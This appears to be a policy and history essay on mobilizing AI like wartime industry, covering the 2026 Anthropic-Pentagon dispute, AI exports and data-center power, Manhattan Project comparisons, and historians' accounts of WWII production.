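The most serious threat to use the act targeted an AI company, Anthropic, rather than its suppliers. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In negotiations over the military's use of its Claude models, Anthropic wanted assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

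On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until Friday to agree. He warned that if the company refused, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain the technology on the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials also threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work.

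It is unclear whether the first threat would have worked. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote that it depended on what the government was demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities helped both sides. An order for Anthropic's existing Claude without the two restrictions would somewhat resemble an ordinary rated order. But Commerce Department rules normally let a supplier refuse a customer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions were such terms. The rules also let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude retrained to do what Anthropic had ruled out would arguably be a new product.

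*When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the case, argues that the act suits physical goods from interchangeable suppliers. A government can order masks from another factory, but it cannot quickly replace a company whose software runs inside classified operations. The essay also notes that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. This weakens the case for compulsion because the government had willing suppliers, though switching to them would take time.

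Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk instead of invoking the act. Trump threatened to "use the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply," according to the complaint reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*. Newspaper reports collected in Tech Policy Press' *A Timeline of the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* show that by early March the two sides were talking again and the military was using Claude in the war with Iran. Anthropic sued on March 9.

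The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about control. An AI company that disapproves of a war can alter its model or refuse to update it after delivery, while a steel company cannot change steel it has already delivered. Many people would also rather have elected officials than a vendor decide what the military may lawfully do. Anthropic answers that companies routinely set conditions on the use of their products, and that the government was punishing it for criticism. Rozenshtein thought Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic.

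The Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts, which have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful and wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic." MeriTalk reports that she also saw a contradiction in Hegseth calling the company a risk days after he had proposed compelling it to supply the military. That proposal makes sense only if the company's product is valuable and safe enough to use.

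On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

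The Pentagon won the right to stop using Claude, but no court decided whether it could have forced Anthropic to provide the model. It is therefore still unclear whether the law allows the government to mobilize AI companies the way Roosevelt mobilized manufacturers.

### Supplying allies, and the Lend-Lease comparison

The leading advocates of sending American AI abroad mostly make a commercial case, although Lend-Lease would be an obvious precedent. In July 2025 the administration announced a program to export what GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes as the full American "technology stack," from infrastructure to applications. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) calls for the United States to become the world's default supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. The America First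 Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the country with the largest ecosystem will win. Smith similarly told the Senate that the fastest first mover would probably win this part of the race.

These are arguments for winning customers, whereas under Lend-Lease the United States gave weapons to countries that could no longer pay for them. The new program would use repayable loans from the Export-Import Bank, the government's export lender, which had more than $100 billion in unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. Lend-Lease arms also helped countries fight a war, which an AI service sold to a foreign ministry rarely does.

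The two programs share one aim, which is to strengthen American security by strengthening friendly countries. But a country that received a tank in 1941 had it in its physical possession. The Carnegie Endowment paper points out that nobody can stockpile AI capabilities, and that a country relying on a remote provider could lose access because of sanctions, a change in company policy or an attack. Allies therefore have good reason to want data centers on their own soil, although they would still depend on foreign companies for the models and chips.

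The paper proposes a loose coalition in which democracies share the work of building compute. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe a cool climate and Australia sunshine, while richer allies could provide capital. The United States, its major allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. Reverse Lend-Lease, the lesser-known program under which Britain and other allies supplied American forces with bases, food and services, is the better precedent for this coalition.

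Spreading data centers among allies can expose them to attack. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. A country that treats data centers as war plants should expect enemies to target them.

### Wartime help without wartime obligations

Critics complain that AI companies want the privileges of war contractors without the duties. In its submission, for example, OpenAI asks for priority for data center equipment, government purchases and guarantees, help with credit, and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. In return, companies could tell the government about AI risks on a "purely voluntary and optional" basis. American manufacturers in the 1940s, by contrast, faced price controls and heavy taxes on wartime profits.

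Chen (2026) argues in *The Big AI State*, a policy brief for the research group Data & Society, that the administration is pursuing an industrial policy on behalf of the AI industry alongside deregulation. Lehane's letter contains a related and awkward contrast, since Lehane warns about China's "commandeered resources" and, eight pages later, asks Washington to reorder the queue for transformers.

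Winter-Levy and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. If a priority rating got the center running a year earlier, its owner would gain roughly that much. Customers pushed down the queue would bear the cost of waiting, and no subsidy would appear in the federal budget.

The industry's best reply is that it is paying for the buildout itself. Smith told the Senate that Microsoft alone would spend more than $80 billion that fiscal year, whereas much of the wartime expansion needed public money. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes the industry as lucrative enough to do without electricity subsidies and calls them "money wasted." In March 2026, major technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay the full cost of the power and infrastructure they need.

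The reply works well against subsidies but not against priority orders, since a company can pay full price for a transformer and still take it from someone else. The pledge is also hard to enforce. Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*, explains that federal regulators and grid operators govern the wholesale market while states mostly control retail rates, and no institution has authority over both.

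His example is PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., which secures power supplies up to three years ahead. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that removing data centers from the demand forecast would have cut the $16.4 billion cost of the 2027–28 auction by about $6.5 billion. Data centers that were not yet running accounted for nearly all of that reduction. Some may never open, partly because developers ask several utilities to supply the same project before choosing a site. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers to keep residents from paying for infrastructure that such projects might never use.

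One think-tank plan, rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, proposes a bargain closer to the wartime one. The government would give very large AI clusters, of at least five gigawatts, faster permits and help with supply chains and power plant financing. In return, the companies would have to protect their systems against attacks by foreign states. The plan argues that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't, so the government should make security a condition of its help.

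Even with a fair bargain, treating data centers as war plants could hurt actual war plants. Sofi cites an analysis that puts 55 percent of American titanium capacity, half of aluminum capacity and 31 percent of steel capacity in the region served by the grid operator PJM. Developers plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centers there, about 30 percent of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. In a war with a major power, munitions and drone factories would also need much more electricity, and a government that had promised data centers priority would have to decide whether to revoke it.

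## Does building advanced AI resemble building the atomic bomb?

People have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. The comparison to nuclear weapons appears to have become the dominant one, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* by the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026). Some people mean that AI is as dangerous as the bomb, so governments should control it the way they control nuclear technology. Others mean that building AI is like building the bomb, so the United States should run the effort as it did in 1942.

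People in the AI industry who compare AI to nuclear technology mostly talk about the danger. Klyman and Piliero, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), note that Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, and that Sam Altman suggested a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, responded to a comparison with Oppenheimer by recommending a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. In these remarks, none of the three called for a crash program. The USCC and Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared building AI to building the bomb, and historians have mostly objected to that comparison.

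Wellerstein complained about loose uses of the name "Manhattan Project" long before the current AI race. In 2013 he found somebody calling for a new one almost every week, for causes that included nutritional supplements and protecting Manhattan from rising seas. The name had come to mean little more than a big government investment. He writes that the leaders of the real project gave little thought to what would follow the war, and that the project ended with the destruction of two cities inhabited mostly by civilians. He would want another only if there were an existential threat comparable to the feared Nazi bomb. He suggests the Human Genome Project as a possible model for work shared among government laboratories, universities and companies. It produced tools and methods for later research, as the Genesis Mission is supposed to do.

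### What the builders knew when they started

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), the historian of science Martin and the philosopher of science Halina give five differences: the state of the science, the clarity of the problem, the concentration of experts, the funding and the fear of Nazi Germany. They argue that the Manhattan Project was less of a scientific gamble than its reputation suggests. When the army took over in 1942, physicists had about half a century of atomic and nuclear research behind them and understood the principles of fission. Most of the remaining problems were in engineering. AI researchers do not understand the principles of intelligence, in machines or in animals, so Martin and Halina thought a crash program in AI would be a much riskier investment.

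The contrast is slightly oversimplified. Nobody had produced a controlled nuclear chain reaction until December 1942, months after the army took charge of the Manhattan Project. Scientists at Los Alamos learned only in 1944 that reactor-made plutonium would not work in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned for it. Still, the scientists knew what they were trying to do and why it should work.

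Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, accept that AGI research was less mature than nuclear physics had been, and ask how anyone could tell when that had changed. They point out that the American government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend the money on. By 1942 scientists had broken the problem into parts, such as enrichment and metallurgy, that separate teams could work on at the same time, so more money could speed up the work.

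Levin and Maas call this stage a "runway." AGI research would reach it once researchers had made the main theoretical breakthroughs and only well-defined work remained. They acknowledge that there may be no runway if the last step is a single cheap discovery that more funding would not speed up.

"Roadmap to a Roadmap: How Could We Tell When AGI Is a 'Manhattan Project ..." argued in 2020 that the "runway", the period when the path to AGI is clear enough for a Manhattan Project-like effort to greatly speed it up, probably still lay ahead. Almost none of the leading labs claimed to have a full plan for AGI, and none had even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded that. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and perhaps the most startling advance of the preceding twelve months, had cost an estimated $12 million in compute to train, less than the combined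 price of a fully loaded F-35's missiles and its pilot's helmet.

Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and they have built far more capable models by adding parameters, data and compute, without the theory of intelligence that Martin and Halina found missing. Their warning about a risky investment has held up poorly. But heavy spending does not prove that AGI is on the runway, since investors also expect income from existing models. Levin and Maas describe an earlier false start, in which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on what people would now call AGI, with only a primitive idea of what it would take.

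The lack of a theory for AI still matters for safety, because developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training, whereas physicists knew what a working bomb would do before the Trinity test.

### The bomb as a finished product

Groves always knew what he had to deliver. Enough of the right atoms in a small enough space will explode, and Martin and Halina write that the rest was a matter of how to pack them. The desert test showed that the bomb worked, but there is no agreed test for AGI. Even researchers who study animals struggle to agree on what counts as general intelligence and how to recognize it.

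An advocate of the comparison could choose a narrower goal whose success is easy to judge, such as an AI that beats the best human at recognizing faces or guiding missiles. But Martin and Halina reply that the comparison would then be about one program among a great many, rather than AGI or AI in general, and that someone would have to make the case for each program.

AI development has no finish line, which makes it easier to fund commercially. A bomb with half the plutonium it needs is useless as a weapon, so Groves depended on a government that would pay for years before it got anything it could use. An AI company can sell each model while it works on the next, which helps explain why AI could get so far without a state program. The lack of a finish line also means that a crash program for AGI might have no obvious point at which to stop.

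### Owners, contractors and experts

In an October 2026 column for the Financial Times, the economic historian Adam Tooze argues that the real difference is political economy, meaning who pays for the technology and who profits from it. He describes the Manhattan Project as a perfect example of industrial policy run by expert officials, which opened an era of state-funded research at large universities. The Trump administration is hostile to that system, so the Manhattan Project is an odd precedent for it to choose. AI came out of the private sector, from the same technical and commercial thinking as search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies at first paid for it out of their large cash reserves, then turned to Wall Street as the race to AGI became more expensive.

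Tooze acknowledges that private companies profited from nuclear weapons. He cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to contractors, who did their best to keep Washington on alert. During the war, though, DuPont agreed to build and run Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

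The chief executives of AI companies decide for themselves what to build, and Tooze thinks their conflicts of interest are enormous. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for rules on the pace of development, they were immediately suspected of wanting regulation that would protect a fragile monopoly. The suspicion may be unfair, but Oppenheimer never faced it because he had no financial stake in the bomb.

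Ownership also affects who works together. Many of Central Europe's best physicists moved to the United States in the 1930s and joined a talented young generation of American physicists. When the country entered the war, the government could direct nearly all of them to a single goal. AI researchers, by contrast, work for competing companies. Martin and Halina doubt that most people who want a Manhattan Project for AI would want the country's experts taken from their jobs and isolated in a remote laboratory under military secrecy.

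This is a good argument against loose uses of the comparison, but it does little to weaken Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a merged project with its core team at a secure site. He could reply that scattered researchers are the problem his project would solve.

### What the bomb cost and what AI costs

In 2019 Martin and Halina listed funding as one difference between AI development and the Manhattan Project, because AI had so little. They estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2019 prices, all spent on one coordinated effort. They thought only a wealthy state could provide such a sum, and probably only in wartime. As a warning about peacetime funding, they cited the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress canceled in 1993, when its expected cost had reached $12 billion. They thought AI might attract investment on the scale of the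 Manhattan Project, but worldwide and over several decades.

Private companies have since far exceeded it. The largest estimate of the AI buildout comes from the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's work for Brookings, reported in a Wall Street Journal article that Tooze (2026) excerpts in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*. The article also gives the amount spent on data center construction in the first seven months of 2026. The table compares these figures with the bomb program's cost and the 2025 spending of four large companies. The percentages in the first, third and fourth rows are approximate and were calculated from the amounts.

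| | What the figure includes | Amount | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946 | Plants, materials, operation and research, but not the bombers | $2.2 billion (about $40 billion today) | 0.2 percent a year on average |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 only | The same | $939 million (about $17 billion today) | 0.4 percent |
| Private data center construction, January to July 2026 | Buildings, but not chips or servers | $37 billion | 0.2 percent |
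| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, 2025 | Capital investment in AI | At least $350 billion | Just over 1 percent |
| Projected buildout, 2025 to 2032 | Data centers and related AI infrastructure | $10.3 trillion (about $1.3 trillion a year) | 3.6 percent a year on average |

The projection is best compared with the Manhattan Project's total, since both are meant to cover a whole effort over several years. By that measure, AI's share of the economy is about seventeen times the bomb's. AI's average share is still nine times the bomb's peak share of 0.4 percent, which is the figure most people use. If the projection is right, companies will spend as much as the entire Manhattan Project cost, in today's dollars, about every eleven days.

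The comparison is inexact, but not by nearly enough to close a gap of nine or seventeen times. The $10.3 trillion is a forecast, and a financial crash or a shortage of electricity could make it much too high. Data centers also do ordinary cloud computing, and many of their chips will serve customers instead of training better models, while everything Groves bought was for the bomb. But the forecast counts only investment, so it leaves out running costs such as researchers' pay, whereas the Manhattan Project's figure includes wages.

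These comparisons depend on which spending is counted. Using only the construction figure could make AI look half as big as the bomb program was in 1944, because that figure omits the chips, the most expensive part. The software engineer Joon Baek instead overstated AI spending in a 2023 essay for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. He compared the Manhattan Project's $30 billion with about $200 billion that he said Google had spent on AI research in a decade, but $200 billion is roughly what Google's parent company spent on all research and development from 2013 to 2022.

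In 2020, Levin and Maas defined a Manhattan-scale AGI effort as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which they thought would put it effectively beyond the private sector. They estimated that it would cost about $80 billion a year. The four companies in the table spent more than four times that in 2025.

### Secrets and scarce materials

Wellerstein calls secrecy the overriding fact of the Manhattan Project. Officials scolded and turned away members of Congress who tried to investigate it, including Harry Truman, then a senator. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to raise the matter on the House floor before he relented. AI companies, by contrast, advertise their work, and Baek pointed out in 2023 that many advances also came from open-source projects such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, so no government, company or university controlled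 the field. He worried that talk of a Manhattan Project would encourage officials to copy the closed practices of the nuclear age.

This difference has probably narrowed. Levin and Maas expected governments to lose interest in openness, perhaps suddenly, once they believed that a sprint to AGI could succeed. Companies became less open first, for commercial reasons, and the makers of the leading American models now keep most of their methods secret. Unlike the Manhattan Project, though, they still sell access to the results.

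The case for a secure national project also depends on secrecy, but Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord argues from this spying that rivals would stay close behind an AI project even if its security were as strict as that at Los Alamos. He concludes that developers cannot put off safety research until just before they build powerful AI, because they would have too little time for it. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's project could not count on a long lead in which to work on safety.

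The bomb itself is a partial counterexample. Although its spies had stolen designs, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, four years after the Americans. It still had to obtain uranium and build plants to process it.

Advanced chips are a physical bottleneck for AI, as uranium and plutonium are for nuclear weapons, and this is probably the closest technical parallel. Several of the works Hatz reviews propose controlling chips much as governments control nuclear material. Chips are tangible and come from few suppliers, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues, who develop the idea in most detail, admit that radioactive material is easier to detect than chips and that releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

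A second serious limit of the analogy is that a stolen AI model is easier to use than a stolen bomb design. Every new atomic bomb needs as much uranium or plutonium as the one before, so a country that steals the design still has to build plants like Hanford to produce the material. A thief who copies a model's weights needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it, unless he wants to run it on a very large scale. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years after 1945, but theft might end a similar lead in AI within weeks.

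The two bottlenecks also arose differently. Groves had to build his own factories because nobody could sell him what he needed, whereas AI companies buy existing chips, though they complain about delays. The similarity between the bottlenecks supports controls on chip exports and better protection of model weights. It is a poor argument for a government program to build AGI, because the program would face the same chip shortage as the companies.

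### Who decides on release

An American president can order the launch of nuclear weapons alone. Gibbons sees something similar in AI, where the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison is useful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make the decision.

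Advanced AI and nuclear weapons cause harm in different ways. A launched nuclear weapon kills people within about half an hour. An AI model does its damage later, when people use it, for example, to attack computer systems or develop biological weapons. The nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a general and improvable technology, according to a Foreign Affairs essay that Gibbons quotes. The Manhattan Project had no customers and delivered its bombs to the army. By Wellerstein's account, fewer than a dozen people discussed the policy for using them. AI companies release models several times a year as an ordinary part of business.

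Gibbons's comparison also overstates how much control there is over AI. A president answers to voters, while a chief executive answers to a board and investors. If the president decides against launching missiles, no competitor will launch them instead, but if the chief executive holds back a model, another company may soon release one like it. Some decisions about AI are easier to reverse than a launch, since a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

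An essay on the forum LessWrong argues, much as Aschenbrenner does, that the state must have the final say over superintelligence, as it does over nuclear weapons. The argument is strong if superintelligence would let its owner defy the state, but it gives no reason for the government to hurry the work or pay for it.

Gibbons concludes that the American government needs space and time to address threats from advanced AI. This is a surprising conclusion to draw from a comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders were in a hurry. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda similarly argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

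### What it would cost to stop

Roosevelt could have canceled the Manhattan Project without hurting the economy. No investor had money in the project, and the country was so short of labor that other war plants would quickly have hired its workers. In the newsletter *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) repeats a colleague's remark that winding the project down would not have caused a massive stock market crash.

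Stopping AI development might hurt the economy. Esteban Actis wrote that the American economy would collapse if the boom ended, so nobody has an incentive to slow down. The Wall Street Journal is more cautious, but warns that much of the investment rests on debt and that an abrupt slowdown could disrupt the wider economy. Other industries may not be able to make up for the lost investment. In the first seven months of 2026, data center construction was about $9 billion higher than a year earlier, while all other private construction was about $46 billion lower.

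The Manhattan Project was hard to stop for other reasons. The Diff's *Longreads Open Thread 145*, summarizing the engineer Brian Potter's history of the project, attributes its early pace to the race with Germany and its later pace to the war in the Pacific. Its leaders also did not want to have spent unprecedented sums on something that contributed nothing to the war, though few people would admit this. Leaders of AI companies probably feel similar pressure. But the project's leaders risked embarrassment and a congressional inquiry, while a failed AI boom would also cost lenders and shareholders a great deal of money.

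Actis's conclusion is too strong, because slowing the most dangerous work would not have to end the boom. When OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, it could keep selling its existing ones. The comparison does fail on this point, though, because in 1944 the president could have stopped American work on the bomb by signing an order. Even if Trump wanted to stop AI, he would need new laws or a hard fight in court, and he would have to accept the risk of a crash.

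### Urgency, scale and danger without the organization

Defenders of the comparison can concede most of these points. Levin and Maas wrote in 2020 that a sprint to AGI would not need a remote government laboratory. The government could secretly support private companies, and the work could take place in many locations, because computing does not have to be as concentrated as physics experiments. They argued that the effort would resemble the Manhattan Project in its "massive funding and strategic urgency." Others would add the danger of the technology. A comparison limited to these three similarities is much easier to defend, but it supports fewer conclusions.

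AI exceeds the Manhattan Project in scale, and it reached that scale without a state program, which makes one look less necessary.

The urgency is harder to judge. Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that concerns about AI did not reach the level of the fear of Hitler. In 2023, leading AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The bomb's builders were driven by a different fear, that Germany would get the weapon first. Someone who fears AI itself has little reason to want it sooner. Advocates of a race need an enemy to justify it, and whether China is one has little to do with the technology.

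The dangers people fear from AI are more like those of 1950s nuclear weapons than those of the Manhattan Project's bombs. Tooze points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy individual cities, but no weapon threatened civilization until the hydrogen bomb. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's CISAC research center, objects even to the comparison with nuclear war. It proposes nuclear winter, the slow global cooling that might follow such a war, as a closer match for the complex disruption it expects from AI. It also warns that thinking of AI as a sudden catastrophe could revive the all-or-nothing attitudes that made the arms race so dangerous. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone would learn more from the later history of arms control than from the Manhattan Project.

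Tooze suspects that people like the Manhattan Project because they know how the story ends. The scientists succeeded and the Allies won the war, so the comparison sounds grave but is reassuring. He writes that people who invoke the project say less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Martin and Halina had made part of this argument earlier, writing that such comparisons draw authority from a famous success. The argument fits Wright, who promised a second Manhattan Project and an American victory together, but not Musk or Senator Josh Hawley, who mentioned nuclear weapons to frighten people.

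Hatz gives the best scholarly defense of the nuclear comparison. She argues that many researchers use it in ways that don't depend on close similarity, while critics usually just list the differences. The comparison gives researchers concepts such as deterrence and lets them discuss ambitious ideas that would otherwise sound naive, such as an international monopoly on compute. It also provides warnings, and here the differences can be as useful as the similarities, because researchers can learn from a nuclear policy that would not work for AI if they can explain why.

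Hatz reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who say the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. China would have good reason to see Aschenbrenner's plan that way when it offers to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that give up their own projects.

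Hatz's defense does not justify the USCC's recommendation. The commissioners wanted Congress to copy a program, and she agrees that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity. She also notes that even careful users of the history cannot check what would have happened if the government had organized the Manhattan Project differently, because there was only one.

Martin and Halina accept one likeness between AI and the Manhattan Project. The project succeeded in producing a device, but its scientists had little say over how governments used it, and the same could happen to the people who build AI. For most other purposes, they prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid. Private owners began building the grid piecemeal, while people argued about its form and who should control it. It needed regulation before it could work on a large scale, and its effects were everywhere but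 hard to pinpoint.

AI resembles the electricity grid more than the bomb in who owns it and how it spreads, but the grid is a worse guide to the danger, since nobody feared that a power station might escape human control. Martin and Halina admit that the comparison is mundane. Someone who took it seriously would study how states came to regulate electric companies, a history closer than that of Los Alamos to the decisions Congress has to make about privately owned AI.

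## What historians say made American war production work

Historians disagree about why American factories could build so many ships and aircraft in the Second World War. The disagreement matters because people who want a new arsenal of democracy recommend what they think worked then. If businessmen succeeded once officials got out of their way, the Pentagon should set a target, pay well and stop interfering. But if production depended on public money and close supervision, a government that wants wartime output has to pay for factories and police the companies that run them.

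### Herman's businessmen and Wilson's bitter partners

Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) is the best-known account that credits business with the success of war production. Herman follows two industrialists, William Knudsen and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser, and gives Knudsen more attention, according to *Book Review*, a very favorable post on the economics blog Noahpinion. Herman argues that the government did best when it stated what it needed and let manufacturers work out how to make it. The publisher praises free enterprise but also says business leaders "put aside their pursuit of profits." Congress did not rely on this restraint and taxed the profits heavily.

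Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) gives a very different account, drawn from business and military records. Wilson found antagonism as well as cooperation, according to *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* (2017), a summary from his own university, UNC Charlotte. He calls business and government "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners." According to a review of the book by the economist Thomas Duncan (2017), Wilson argues that companies came out of the First World War with memories of regulation, seizures and an excess-profits tax, and that a Senate committee then investigated arms makers as "merchants of death." Companies were wary of war work in 1940, so the government financed much of the expansion itself.

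Wilson also explains why Americans remember it differently. During the war, the National Association of Manufacturers ran a "Production for Victory" tour, and corporations bought radio advertisements crediting free enterprise. Another reviewer, Taylor Jaworski (*Journal of Economic History*, 2017), thinks the campaign convinced voters, since pro-business rhetoric dominated the 1942 midterm elections.

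Jaworski admires Wilson's book, while Duncan thinks its evidence is more mixed than its thesis. Wilson stresses the growing number of subcontractors, but large firms dominated the main contracts. Business leaders headed several of the new agencies, and General Motors and DuPont found large loopholes in the wartime taxes. These objections do little to support Herman's account, because Duncan still emphasizes the government's role when he argues that big companies benefited more from it than Wilson acknowledges.

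The fight over car production in 1941 is a good test of the two accounts. Carmakers had used 18 percent of the country's steel and 80 percent of its rubber in 1939, so an all-out arms program would need the materials they were using. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, describes how industry leaders resisted cutbacks, arguing wrongly that they could convert only a small part of their plant to military work. Their fear of idle factories was reasonable after ten years of depression. Roosevelt, government economists and other New Dealers pushed for faster cuts. Officials in the Office of Production Management repeated the industry's fears and favored delay, even though Knudsen, who led the agency, knew more about mass production than anyone in Washington.

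Robert McNamara was blamed for central planning at the 2024 congressional hearing. Wilson also blames him, but for accelerating privatization, which Wilson thinks produced a larger and less regulated arms industry. Both criticisms can be true, since McNamara centralized decisions in the Pentagon while leaving more of the production to private firms.

### Public factories and limits on profit

Sankar and Anduril's executives talk a great deal about wartime factories but much less about who owned them. A carmaker might be willing to make aircraft engines but unwilling to pay for a plant it would not need after the war. The federal government created the Defense Plant Corporation in August 1940 to solve this problem. The corporation paid for the building and the machine tools, kept ownership and leased the plant to the manufacturer. If the war ended early, taxpayers rather than the manufacturer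 would be left with an empty factory.

The historian Otis Graham estimated that the corporation built about 30 percent of the plant capacity that mobilization depended on. The army and navy owned other plants that contractors operated. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, estimates that government-owned manufacturing capital equaled 8 percent of the privately owned stock in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944. So by 1944 the government owned about a third of all U.S. manufacturing capital, and Knudsen's businessmen were often running government-owned factories.

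The government also limited what the businessmen could earn. Many early cost-plus contracts had a fixed fee, so a company earned no extra profit by letting its costs rise. From April 1942 officials could also reopen contracts, a process called renegotiation. Suppose a company agreed to make 10,000 pumps at $100 each, expecting them to cost $90. If practice cut the cost to $60, the company would make $400,000 instead of the $100,000 it expected. Officials could look at its accounts for the year, decide that the profit was excessive and take some of it back.

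Sankar objects to a very similar rule today. His American Affairs essay describes a shipbuilder that tried Palantir's software and liked it, but didn't buy it because the savings would have gone back to the Pentagon when the contract came up again. He is right about the incentives, but wartime contractors worked under a harsher version of the rule and their output still soared. They had huge orders, and the public would not have forgiven them for holding back.

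Besides facing renegotiation, companies paid an excess-profits tax on earnings above their normal level, which was measured by prewar profits or invested capital. Congress raised the rate to 90 percent in 1942 and later to 95 percent. Duncan notes that businesses complained the tax made war work financially risky.

Other controls dealt with shortages. Millions of people were earning good wages with less to buy, so prices would have risen sharply without controls. In April 1942 the Office of Price Administration froze most prices at the highest level each seller had charged that March. A price freeze on its own empties the shops, so the government also rationed tires, gasoline, sugar, meat and other goods. How much civilians gave up is uncertain. *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (Rockoff 2025) uses a series in which total consumption was higher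 in every war year than in 1940, whereas the VoxEU column's adjusted figure per person was lower. As Rockoff acknowledges, official prices are a poor guide when people cannot buy what they want at those prices.

The War Production Board allocated metals from the top down under the Controlled Materials Plan. It estimated how much of each metal would be available in the next quarter and divided that amount among the army, the navy and other claimants. These claimants allotted shares to their contractors, who passed portions on to their suppliers. Unlike priority ratings, the allotments could not exceed the estimated supply.

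The board also ordered companies to stop making certain products or switch to others. Car production ended on February 22, 1942, and half-finished assemblies and many specialized tools were sent to be melted down. The board made whiskey distillers devote 60 percent of their production to industrial alcohol. The government could also seize plants, and did so sometimes to break strikes over wages and sometimes because the owners had performed badly or refused to follow union membership rules.

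The Defense Production Act preserves some of these powers, but it has nothing like renegotiation.

### Willow Run

Willow Run, the B-24 bomber plant outside Detroit that Brose cited to Congress, eventually became an impressive factory, but it took longer than almost anyone had promised.

In January 1941 Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated Aircraft, which had designed the B-24 bomber. By 4 a.m. the next day, in his hotel room, he had sketched a plant that would finish one bomber an hour, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. He estimated that it would need 100,000 workers and cost $200 million. Consolidated's president was unconvinced and offered Ford a contract for 1,000 wing sections instead.

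Henry Ford did not want government financing, but the public still paid for his company's factory. The company built it, sold it to the government and leased it back.

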